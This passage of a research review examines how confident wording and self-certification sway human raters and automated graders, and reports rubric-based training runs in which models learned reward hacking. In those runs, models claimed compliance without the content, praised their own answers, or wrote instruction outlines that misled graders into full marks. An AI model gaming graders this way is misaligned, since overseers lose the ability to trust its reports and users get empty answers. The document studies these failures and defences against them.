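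Another instruction in *Rubricon* protects answers that admit missing information. Before adding a criterion that requires a specific figure or citation, the system must check whether the answer could have got that detail from the prompt, ordinary reasoning or common knowledge. If not, a grader checking only that the detail is present would reward an invented one and penalise an answer that admitted the gap. The system must then skip the criterion or reword it so that the honest answer passes. Whether a model gets credit for admitting that it lacks information can therefore depend on which of these instructions shaped the rubric.

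In an example from Liu and Wang, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. One answer asks for the rate. The other assumes 3% a year and reports $336,960.71, although the correct figure at that rate is $291,271.50. Human experts preferred the first answer, and their rubric rewarded it for not calculating while the rate was missing. It looks like *Rubricon*'s check would flag that criterion. The rubric from Liu and Wang's system accepted either a request for the rate or a clearly stated assumption, and separately required correct arithmetic. Liu and Wang's grader preferred the first answer in all six runs.

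This single case was chosen to show a disagreement between systems, so it doesn't establish which approach works better overall. It does suggest that a criterion can avoid the conflict by accepting both an honest request and a labelled assumption. *Rubricon*'s pruning step as a whole raised its rubrics' average correlation with experts' rankings of answers from 0.395 to 0.408. But pruning also removes criteria that weaker models pass more often than stronger ones, so the gain can't be attributed to the hedging check.

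A developer could combine the two approaches by telling the grader to give no credit for confidence or doubt. If the grader complied, the result would resemble stripping those expressions before grading. But the grader might not comply. In EMBER, the question-answering graders only had to decide whether an answer was correct, and hedges still changed their verdicts.

### From a grader's preference to a trained model

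None of these measurements shows how much training would lead a model to exploit the preference. If the raters' 9% difference means that plain text beats hedged text 54.5 times in 100, and wording caused all of it, the logistic formula gives a score gap of about 0.18 points. With the same preference data, the effect on the model still depends on β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the developer chooses. A model that hedged half its answers before training would, at the optimum, hedge 45.5% of them with β = 1 and about 14% with β = 0.1.

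A reward model's large bonus for certain wording has no effect if the model in training never produces that wording. Tests that attach phrases to finished answers can't show which phrases a model will produce during training, including ones nobody thought to test. Liu and Wang found that training with the most accurate of the pairwise rubric-based reward models they compared produced a model that claimed to comply and scored lower on an instruction-following test than it had before training.

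## Editing studies: removing confidence and leaving the content unchanged

A developer can have raters score both the original answer and a version edited to remove the confident wording, which measures how much that wording affects the score. The developer can also show raters only the edited version, so that the wording can't affect their ratings. Both uses require an edit that changes only the confidence. The editor has to find the words that express confidence and decide what to put in their place, and a mistake at either step can change the answer's content.

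### Finding the words

Matching against a word list takes the least work of any method. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts hedges such as "might" and "probably" and boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely". It ignores a match if a word like "not" or "never" appears among the three words before it. Negation matters even more when deleting words, because removing "definitely" from "The cost was not definitely ten million pounds" changes the sentence from doubting the figure to denying it. In the bridge answer, this list would find "definitely" and "probably" but miss "I am unsure", because it includes "uncertain" but not "unsure". It would also miss the verification claim and the self-certification.

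A language model can recognise confidence phrases that nobody listed, but which ones it finds depends on its instructions. The prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) asks for hedges that would fit a sentence on any topic and excludes phrases that mention historical records. A developer who used this prompt to remove confidence claims would probably leave "I checked this against official records" in place. Models also pick out phrases that aren't about confidence. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash occasionally extracted words about the onset or severity of a finding. It also extracted "difficult to assess" 11 times, and the researchers removed those cases because the phrase was more about what the image could show.

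The editor also needs to know which statement a phrase applies to. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes earlier datasets that mark both the uncertain word and the part of the sentence it covers. "Though I am unsure" applies to the price of the bridge, not its opening date, so an editor who moves doubts into a separate field has to attach this doubt to the price.

People don't fully agree on these judgements either. When Rathi and colleagues sorted models' expressions into weak, moderate and strong certainty, individual annotators matched the agreed category 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language. Automatic classifiers did almost as well.

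### Scoring how assertive a whole text sounds

Confidence can also come from a whole passage instead of any one phrase. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict human ratings of a text's assertiveness. Human coders rated 800 texts, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and scientific findings. The fine-tuned model's mean squared error was less than half that of earlier methods.

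They then tested the scorer on explanations of why political statements were true or false. Each explanation had an original, a more assertive and a less assertive version, and 467 Americans rated how assertive the explanations sounded. The scorer's predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.55, and so accounted for about 30% of the variation. Among the explanations written to sound unassertive, the correlation was only 0.04. The scorer could therefore flag a highly assertive answer, but it is poor at judging which of two cautious answers sounds less assertive.

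Predicted assertiveness was almost uncorrelated (0.064) with the model's internal certainty, measured as the model's stated confidence score after the researchers calibrated it. The figure probably exaggerates how badly models match their tone to their confidence, because the researchers had set the tone of two of the three versions by instruction. Among the original explanations alone, the correlation was 0.15, and a separate comparison found a rank correlation of 0.3.

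The certainty scores may have a further problem. An appendix treats scores near 50 out of 100 as the most likely to reflect a lack of information, which suggests that 0 meant "certainly false". If the correlations used that scale, a model that was sure a statement was false would count as uncertain, which could hide a link between tone and confidence.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using such scores in RLHF to make sure that the two answers in a comparison are equally assertive, so that the reward model would learn nothing about tone. But if an editor made answers more or less assertive to achieve this, a well-founded answer and a guess would sound equally sure.

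### Editing the bridge answer

The bridge answer included the word "definitely" about the bridge opening in 1932, a claim that the date had been checked against official records, a price with two hedges, and a claim that the answer was complete and accurate. The table shows how different edits would change it. The percentages and the search record are invented.

| Edit | What the rater reads | What the rater loses |
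|---|---|---|
| Delete all four kinds of statement | "It opened in 1932. It cost about ten million pounds." | The warning about the price |
| Make the doubtful claim less specific | "It opened in 1932. It cost millions of pounds." | The figure |
| Move confidence to a standard field | "It opened in 1932 [95%]. It cost about ten million pounds [60%]." | The tone, but not the doubt |
| Replace the verification claim with a record | "It opened in 1932 [one search; no official records opened]." | Only the model's own account of its work |
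| Reveal the original after a first rating | The short version, then the full answer | The warning, until after the first rating |

Deleting "probably" turns a hedged claim into a flat one, which can remove a lot of information about whether the claim is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped claims that a Qwen model made from its own knowledge by how confidently they were worded. Claims with phrases like "I am confident" were right 79.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for "I believe" or "likely" and 28.3% for "not sure" or "possibly". Claims with no such wording were right 58.7% of the time. If the wording were removed, a rater would know only that about 62% of all the claims were right. A Llama model showed the same order. The system also produced numerical confidence estimates, so an ordinary chatbot's hedges may be less informative.

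An editor has to rewrite a sentence when deleting the confidence phrase would change its meaning. For example, taking "I would be surprised if" out of "I would be surprised if it cost less than four million pounds" reverses the claim. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims to be less specific, making them more accurate but less informative. "It cost millions of pounds" is true under all three of the published totals for the bridge. But the rater would then be approving a sentence the model didn't write. It would make more sense to train the model to produce the vaguer sentence itself, which the paper also does.

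The model can supply the numbers for a standard confidence field. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model breaks its answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. An editor could instead convert the model's expressions of uncertainty into numbers using scores from people. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) asked people to score such expressions from 0 to 100 and averaged at least three scores for each. The average shows what readers take a phrase to mean, which may differ from how often the model is right when it uses that phrase. Raters may also favour high numbers, as the reward models tested by Leng and colleagues did, so the field should stay hidden until raters have given a first rating.

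It is better to replace verification claims with a record of the check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* includes a similar edit, in which a language model rewrites an answer to add the results of a fact-check. Those results show whether the answer's claims are right, whereas a tool record shows only what the model did. The record should come directly from the software that ran the searches, because a model's summary of it would be another verification claim.

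### What else a rewrite changes

Language models can alter the strength of claims when they rewrite text, a problem that *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) calls certainty distortion. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. The frequency of hedges fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while that of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed. The drop is consistent with writing assistants removing hedges, but the comparison can't establish that they did.

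A rewrite can also strengthen a claim that contains no hedge. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) describes how a summary can turn a finding about particular participants into a general statement, and how changing past tense to present can broaden a result. For example, "The drug helped most of the patients" might become "The drug helps patients". A check for removed hedges would miss this change.

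*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges, while formal hedges became relatively more prominent. If an editor of chatbot answers similarly removed "I guess" but kept "it is possible that", raters would give different treatment to two models that had expressed equal doubt.

Careful instructions can't fully solve this, because a claim's strength is part of its content. *Style over Substance?* (2026), on bias in automated peer review, tells a rewriter to use fewer hedges and more boosters without altering the "substantive strength or scope" of the claims. But removing "may" from "This may lower blood pressure" makes the claim stronger. A developer who strips hedges has to accept that change and check for other changes. A checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via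 Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) could help. It covers whether a summary adds unsupported confidence, misstates a probability or presents one source's claim as a broader consensus, all of which would also be mistakes in a stripped answer.

### Rewriting twice to measure the bias

Suppose a language model makes an assertive answer neutral and the answer's score falls. The fall may not be due to the tone, because the rewriter may also have shortened the answer or changed its formatting. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for such side effects by rewriting twice. The rewriter makes the assertive answer neutral, then makes the neutral version assertive again. The estimated value of the assertive tone is

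R(second rewrite, assertive) − R(first rewrite, neutral),

where R is the reward model's score. The original answer doesn't appear in the formula. Both versions that do appear came from the rewriter, so any change it always makes affects both scores and cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by measuring whether beginning with a vowel affected the score a reward model gave a review, which it shouldn't. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Based on that rewrite alone, an opening vowel would appear to lower the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the corrected version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.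 Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added.

The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the score independently of the attribute. The first assumption could fail for confidence. If a rewriter adds facts when it makes an answer assertive and drops them when it makes one neutral, their effects won't cancel out, and the method will count their value as an effect of tone. This is a real risk because the cautious answers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues were shorter and may have contained fewer facts. A developer could check by counting the facts in both versions.

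The estimate also depends on which answers the developer starts with. Removing confidence from assertive answers may change scores by a different amount than adding it to plain ones. Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately, and the effect of removal is the relevant one for stripping.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness, but not to confidence. They found that reward models may appear to prefer long answers mainly because the answers being compared also differ in other ways. Comparing the number of hedges in chosen and rejected answers could be misleading for the same reason.

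In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, including jargon and vagueness, and had three people judge each pair. Confidence wasn't one of the features, but the same design would provide the missing test of how people rate answers that differ only in confident wording. It would need more pairs, because 100 give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

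### Adjusting the scores instead of the text

A developer can also leave the answers alone and estimate how much of their success comes from style. Chatbot Arena, a website later called LMArena and now Arena, shows users answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the logistic formula that turns these votes into scores:

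P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γz).

Here β is a model's strength, z is the difference between the two answers in a feature of style, and γ is how much voters value that feature. For length, z is the difference in tokens (words or parts of words) divided by the total, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens give about 0.02, while answers of 500 and 20 give 0.92. After the adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had the largest effect.

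In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added emojis and emotional tone to the analysis, using a language model to label tone. In Arena's votes, neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Removing claims of confidence may make answers more neutral, so a developer should remove them from both answers in a pair. Otherwise, the unedited answer could win because of its tone.

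The formula could also include counts of boosters and hedges, but both analyses are observational, which would be a particular problem for confidence. If confident answers are right more often, γ will partly measure the effect of being right, and removing it will penalise accurate models. Adding a term for whether each answer is right would reduce this problem on questions with an answer key.

Two other methods change the reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the weights that turn the model's internal representation of an answer into a score, and it covers confidence among other attributes. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. This reduced disagreement with people's majority choices from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. Using this training for confidence would resemble a flat penalty, because the assertive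 version would lose even when it was right. Marking the two versions as tied would be closer to stripping the confidence.

### Splitting answers into bare claims

Fact-checking systems already produce something close to stripped text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes one called Claimify, which splits an answer into sentences, removes unverifiable content, discards sentences whose ambiguity it can't resolve and breaks the rest into separate claims. It would probably keep the date and price from the bridge answer and drop "though I am unsure", and it might also drop "probably".

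One of Metropolitansky and Larson's tests for an extracted claim is entailment, which means the claim must be true if the source text is true. They had a language model apply this test to 80 claims, and its verdicts differed from theirs on five. The same test could flag hedges that an editor has dropped. "It probably cost about ten million pounds" can be a reasonable statement about a bridge that turned out to cost six million, so it doesn't entail "It cost about ten million pounds."

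Hedges can also be lost when an extraction prompt doesn't mention them. The prompt in *Justified or Just Convincing?* lists numbers, dates, calculations and causal claims, but not how confidently the answer states them. If the extracted claims leave out the hedges, a hedged error and a confident one get the same verdict, as they would if wording about confidence had been deliberately removed.

Splitting an answer into claims introduces errors. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that FActScore, which measures how much of an answer a trusted source supports, gives different results depending on how the answer is split. FActScore also counts splitting mistakes against the model that wrote the answer. Similarly, a bad edit during training would penalize the model for the editing mistake by lowering the reward for a good answer.

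### Rewarding the edited answer

Raters score only the edited answer, but training changes the probability of every word in the original. An above-average score makes those words roughly more likely and a below-average score makes them less likely, so the probability of "definitely" still changes with each update. If the edit always removes the word and the word doesn't affect the rest of the answer, these changes cancel out over many answers. This agrees with the earlier result that stripping leaves the odds of "definitely" unchanged for any given content.

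Calibration can still shift, because training changes the content. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and writes "definitely" in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and "probably" in the rest. Training then raises its accuracy to 90% without changing those habits:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 60% right | 90% right |
| Answers with "definitely" | 75% right | 95% right |
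| Answers with "probably" | 33% right | 75% right |

Most answers marked "probably" used to be wrong but are now right, so a reader who had learned to distrust the word would reject many good answers.

A deleted phrase can also gain or lose reward through the words that follow it. For example, a model may give fewer details after writing "I am not sure". Raters who like details will score the answer lower even though they never see the phrase, and training will then discourage the phrase.

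A length penalty can have a similar effect. If the developer deducts 0.01 points for every word of the original answer, adding "though I am unsure" lowers the score by 0.04 points. With β = 0.1, a model that began by adding the phrase half the time would end up adding it 40% of the time. The developer can avoid this by measuring the length of the edited answer instead.

If the editor misses some confident phrases, training rewards the model for using them more. Suppose a word list covers 95% of the confident phrases a model uses, and raters give an answer 0.41 extra points for each one they see, as in the first "definitely" example. With β = 0.1, the missed phrases would grow from 5% of the model's confident phrases to about 75%. A list that works well on the starting model can therefore fail during training, and the developer would need to keep checking new answers.

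Other cues, such as jargon, can make an answer seem authoritative without any claim of confidence. In the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two answers had jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time, though the answers also differed in other ways that may explain the choice. In the rewritten pairs, reward models' scores didn't match people's choices in more than half the pairs testing jargon and more than half of those testing vagueness, so a reward model may score answers with such cues higher even when people don't prefer them.

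Precise details and citations are harder to deal with, because they can be useful evidence as well as decoration. Deleting them would remove content the rater needs, so it is better to have someone check them or to use graders that must quote supporting evidence.

### A pilot

None of these studies trained a model on human ratings of answers with the claims of confidence removed. A pilot could do this in stages, starting with the cheapest test.

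The researchers would first check whether anyone can recover the original tone. They would take pairs of answers with the same facts, one assertive and one hedged, strip the tone from both, and ask people or a trained classifier which one was originally assertive. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the edit has left clues to the tone. With unrelated answers, a classifier could succeed just by noticing that hedged answers contain fewer facts. The scorer from Ghafouri and colleagues would be a weak check because it is least reliable on texts with little assertiveness.

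The next study would test whether removing these claims makes ratings more accurate. Raters would compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. One group would see the original answers and another the edited ones, and the researchers would count how often each group preferred the right answer. They should test a well-calibrated model as well as an overconfident one, because deleting useful hedges could make ratings less accurate. A third group could see the edited answers with tool records attached.

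The last stage would train one model on ratings of the original answers and another on ratings of the edited answers. The researchers would then count how often statements in each model's unedited answers are true, grouping them by whether they contain "definitely", "probably" or neither. Comparing these figures with the starting model's would show whether training had preserved calibration, and a search for new confident phrases would show whether the model trained on edited answers had learned to express confidence in ways the editor misses.

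The worked rating model gives a rough idea of how many ratings the pilot needs. At a 70% chance of being right, it gave assertive answers an average score of 0.88 and hedged ones 0.82. If every rating is a pass or a fail, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / (0.88 − 0.82)² ≈ 550.

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The stripped answers score 0.85 in the same model, and detecting the smaller gap between them and the assertive answers would take about 2,030 ratings per group.

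The formula also assumes independent ratings. If each person rates 20 answers and any two ratings from the same person correlate at 0.05, the researchers need 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many ratings, or about 1,070 per group instead of 550.

Asking raters to choose between two versions of the same answer takes fewer judgements. About 195 independent choices would be enough to detect a 60–40 preference. If the preference is only 54.5–45.5, as the stored choices between plain and hedged text suggested, the test would need about 970. The training stage also needs several runs for each condition, because two models trained on the same ratings can differ by chance.

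## Training runs in which claims of correctness earned reward or were penalised

Several research teams have trained models with graders that rewarded claims of correctness, and some have tried to prevent this. The graders in all of these runs were language models, so the results show how training can exploit an automated grader that accepts such claims, but are only indirect evidence about human raters.

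### Two recipes under the same grader

Wang and colleagues prepared small models for reinforcement learning in two ways, both using a larger teacher model that could see the rubric for each question. In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher wrote complete answers and the small model learned to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation, the small model wrote the answers without seeing the rubric. At each step, the teacher supplied probabilities for the next word, and the small model learned to match them.

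Reinforcement learning then worked the same way for both. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and an automated grader, Qwen3-32B, marked every criterion as met or unmet. For example, an answer to a science question about how the pH of water depends on temperature earns ten points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7. The grader's instructions did not mention claims of correctness.

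To find such claims, Wang and colleagues searched the answers for references to the rubric and for phrases about the answer's own correctness, structure or length. They then had the same grader score the flagged answers again. This time it had to ignore these claims unless something else supported them, and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. Unflagged answers kept their scores. After 600 training steps on science questions, the results were:

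| | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Average score, original grading | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average score, flagged answers regraded | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The original scores make the two recipes look similar, with a gap of 0.064. After regrading, the gap is 0.485.

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model whose training began with fine-tuning wrote that the derivation was presented, that each section was clearly labelled and that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and it got full marks. The other model wrote out actual formulas and got 0.648.

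Some of the fall in scores may come from stricter grading. The new instructions withheld credit for claims of correctness, but they also required a quotation for every content criterion, which could lower the score of an honest answer too. Flagged answers lost about 0.57 points each on average in the fine-tuning run, and the few flagged answers in the distillation run lost roughly 0.3. The distillation answers may also have contained empty claims, or the new instructions may have been harsher. Regrading a sample of unflagged answers with the new instructions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

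The collapse also doesn't appear in every measurement of the fine-tuning recipe. For their final comparison, Wang and colleagues had a different grader, GPT-4o-mini, score answers to 500 held-out science questions, and told it to discount any claims of correctness. With the larger of two Qwen students, the fine-tuning recipe scored 0.815 and the distillation recipe 0.829. With the smaller student, the scores were 0.682 and 0.735. These answers may come from a different point in training, and the grader may be lenient. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared GPT-4o-mini, under ordinary instructions, with a panel of three stronger models. For 19.8% of criteria on science questions, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that a majority of the panel withheld.

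The 75.2% figure is therefore good evidence that training can fill a model's answers with claims that they are correct, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning usually has this effect.

### Where the claims may have come from

Wang and colleagues suspect that the student learned to claim compliance from the teacher's answers. For fine-tuning, they told the teacher to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric. Its answers may have contained statements of compliance alongside real content, and the student would have learned both. Reinforcement learning could then make the statements more common by rewarding them whenever the grader wrongly counted them as evidence. In distillation, the student wasn't trained to reproduce the teacher's complete answers, so it may have picked up fewer of these statements.

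Deleting the statements from the teacher's answers before fine-tuning would test this explanation. Wang and colleagues instead ran a version in which the teacher wasn't instructed to maximise its score. That model learned a different trick, writing instructions for an answer. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications but did neither, and the grader gave it 30 points out of 30.

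By step 896, a rule had flagged 42.6% of that model's answers as outlines of this kind. The rule looked for at least five bullet points beginning with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide", so it could also catch legitimate advice. Regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Stripping would have done little here, because an outline may not contain any claim of correctness.

Empty claims can also weaken the training signal. At step 600 of the first fine-tuning run, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of the questions. This kind of reinforcement learning depends on differences in score between answers, so on those questions the rubric did not train the model to favour an answer with a derivation over one that only claimed to have it.

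### Credit only for what the grader can quote

GPT-4o-mini was instructed to judge each criterion twice, first as an ordinary grader would and then ignoring any claims made for the grader's benefit. It had to support its verdicts with exact quotations from the answer and their line numbers, and a script checked the quotations. Qualities of the whole answer, such as its organisation, needed no quotation.

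The instructions let the grader withdraw credit for a criterion only if the answer clearly made claims of correctness in place of content, the grader was highly confident of this, and the grader named the criterion. These conditions were meant to keep answers from losing credit for real content because they also claimed to be correct.

A quotation shows that the answer contains certain words, but not that they are true. If a criterion asked whether the model had consulted official records, the grader could quote "I checked this against official records" and the script would accept it.

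The automatic checks also had little effect on the scores when the fine-tuning run was regraded. The grader's new verdicts lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and removing credit for missing or inadequate quotations lowered it only slightly further, to 0.404. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the grader following its new instructions.

Wang and colleagues used the discounting instructions to measure their models, not to train them. The regraded answers came from a model that had adapted to the old instructions. A model trained under the new ones would adapt to those instead, perhaps by writing sentences that can be quoted and that name a formula without deriving it. The study shows that discounting can expose empty claims after training, but not that training with it would prevent those claims or whatever the model might write in their place.

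### A planted preference for self-praise

An ordinary grader has many preferences at once, and nobody knows the true quality of each answer, so it is hard to tell which preference a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting a known preference. This is a different team from the one that compared fine-tuning with distillation, and it calls its test environment CHERRL. The reward was

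ordinary score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if a second grader detects the planted feature and 0 if it doesn't. In two of the runs, the feature was explicit self-praise. The bonus was large, since the team counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as success.

They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and, separately, on health questions. Then they tested the first set of models on IFBench, which measures how well a model follows instructions, and the second on HealthBench, which covers health conversations:

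| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The bonus for self-praise left both models worse than before reinforcement learning, and it did more damage than any other planted preference. Each row comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

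Another automated grader could miss this damage. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The CHERRL team suspects that the test's grader also favours the patterns the model had learned. The health model, however, scored lower with the bonus (8.5) than without it (10.6).

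Self-praise began at step 478 for instructions and step 460 for health questions, later than the other preferences the model learned to exploit, which it began exploiting between steps 68 and 301. The team dated the start of self-praise to the point where the bonus had noticeably raised average rewards and self-praise had become common in high-scoring answers. A 400-step pilot would have shown no problem with self-praise, though the number of steps would differ for another model or training setup.

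The delay fits a pattern in the early answers. In answers from the first 60 steps, the team compared the odds of each feature appearing in successful and unsuccessful ones. The odds of self-praise in successful answers were 0.53 times those in unsuccessful answers on instructions, and 0.57 times on health questions. For example, if 20% of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 12% of successful ones did. The features the model discovered sooner had higher ratios, so ordinary training may have encouraged them along with good answers.

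These ratios show that self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones. Deleting it would therefore have kept a trusting grader from being misled, but a grader that already knew to distrust self-praise would have lost a small clue to an answer's quality. The figures come from one small model, and a more capable one might praise its answers more selectively.

Once the model had found a rewarded habit, the size of the bonus hardly affected how quickly the habit spread. The team tried bonuses from 0.3 to 1 and attributes the similar speeds to how hard each pattern was to write. The training method may also contribute. In its standard form, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for all the answers to that question and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose k of G answers contain self-praise and they are otherwise equally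 good. Each self-praising answer then gets an adjusted reward of

√((G − k) / k),

and the size of the bonus has cancelled out. With one such answer in eight, the adjusted reward is √7, or about 2.65, whether the bonus was 0.3 or 1. With four in eight it is 1, and with eight in eight the formula's numerator is zero, so the praise no longer gives any answer an advantage. Answers usually differ in quality too, so a tiny bonus would often have less effect than this.

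### Adding a criterion against self-praise

The same arithmetic applies to penalties. If one of eight equally good answers praises itself, even a small deduction gives it an adjusted reward of −2.65. When the answers differ a lot in quality, a small deduction changes little. A developer could therefore use a small penalty for self-certification to break ties without outweighing the content.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow detailed instructions. An answer earned 1 point if the grader found that it met every criterion in its rubric and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the model began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader.

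The researchers responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. The first required the response to be clean and free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the second required it to be complete, with no cut-off final sentence. Because the reward was all-or-nothing, a response that failed either criterion received no reward.

He and colleagues write that the added criteria fully addressed the problem in their experiments, but their evidence is a comparison of examples. When asked for five number jokes for a kindergarten class, the model trained with the criteria wrote five jokes. The model trained without them followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, told the user it had followed the instructions, and then revised and repeated the list. They don't report how often either model added such text, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

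The researchers had also trained the grader on human experts' verdicts. Its agreement with experts rose from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 score, which reflects both its wrong positive verdicts and the positives it missed. In another pair of examples, the model trained under the original grader wrote a party invitation, then repeatedly recounted its exclamation marks and rewrote it. The model trained under the improved grader just wrote the invitation. A more accurate grader may therefore have removed part of the incentive for self-praise without any rule about it.

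An example with invented numbers shows what an imperfect rule against self-praise might do. An answer has a chance a of passing all the other criteria. Self-praise raises this chance to 0.6 by misleading the grader, but 60% of the time the grader notices the self-praise and fails the answer. If these events are independent, the self-praising answer earns a point with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Self-praise therefore raises the expected score only when a is below 0.24. Training would remove it from decent answers but leave it in the worst ones, much as a flat penalty on assertive wording did in the earlier model.

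If the grader missed self-praise only 5% of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.03. In a real grader, the two events may not be independent, because a sentence that leads the grader to rate an answer as perfect might also lead it to classify that sentence as harmless.

Huang and colleagues (2025) used similar defences in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, which the CHERRL team cites among reports of graders being exploited in ordinary training. They looked for recurring tricks in early answers with suspiciously high rewards, then added criteria against those tricks, including one against self-praise, to later stages of training. These criteria target tricks the model has already used, but they don't cover a trick that appears only later, as self-praise did in CHERRL.

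The CHERRL team built an agent that compares a model's answers from different points in training without seeing the planted bonus. It dated the start of self-praise to steps 482 and 454, within six steps of the team's own dates. A simpler monitor that judged samples from each step separately put the first start at step 332 and missed the second. A developer who strips confident wording could use a similar agent to look for new phrases that the editor is missing.

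### When a ban on praise also covers doubt

*Kimi K2* (2025) is the technical report on a large open-weight model released by Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. On tasks with checkable results, the developers rewarded the model for getting the result right. On open-ended tasks, the model graded its own outputs against rubrics, which banned any sentence explaining why the answer was good or how it fulfilled the request.

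The rules also marked answers down for disclaimers and hedges. The developers warn that the rules may therefore favour answers that sound confident, and that the model may overstate its certainty on ambiguous questions, but they do not measure either effect. Later Kimi models may use different rules.

A rule against self-assessment can easily penalise doubt along with praise, because both can take the form of a comment on the answer. In the bridge example, it could penalise "though I am unsure" as well as "This answer is complete and accurate", removing a useful warning along with an empty claim. People treat plain answers much like assertive ones, so a model that learned to state the price without the warning could mislead readers even if it used no boosters.

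The criterion that He and colleagues added is narrower and mentions only very verbose self-evaluation. A short doubt about the price would probably go unpenalised, but a short boast might too. A better rule would penalise general statements that the answer is good and explicitly exempt doubts about particular claims. The developer could test whether the grader can tell the two apart by giving it examples of each before training.

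### Credit for missing content without any claim

Automated graders also give credit for missing content when an answer doesn't claim to contain it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained models under a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, it counted how often the training grader newly marked a criterion as met and all three models on a stronger panel disagreed.

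| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the grader treated something absent or unstated as present. In others, it accepted one part of a two-part requirement, or a passage on roughly the right topic. Removing claims of correctness would not fix these mistakes, but a better grader reduced them substantially.

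Even the stronger grader did not guarantee better answers. The panel preferred the model after reinforcement learning when judging answers against the rubrics, but similarly strong graders preferred the model from before that training when judging overall quality without the rubrics. The trained model's answers covered more of the points in the rubrics but were less factually correct and less concise, so a rubric can encourage unsupported statements even when the grader applies it well.

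Another approach is to remove a random selection of criteria at each training step, as *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did, so that the model cannot rely on any one of them being rewarded. Removing about half the criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from a stronger grader late in training, from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical ones.

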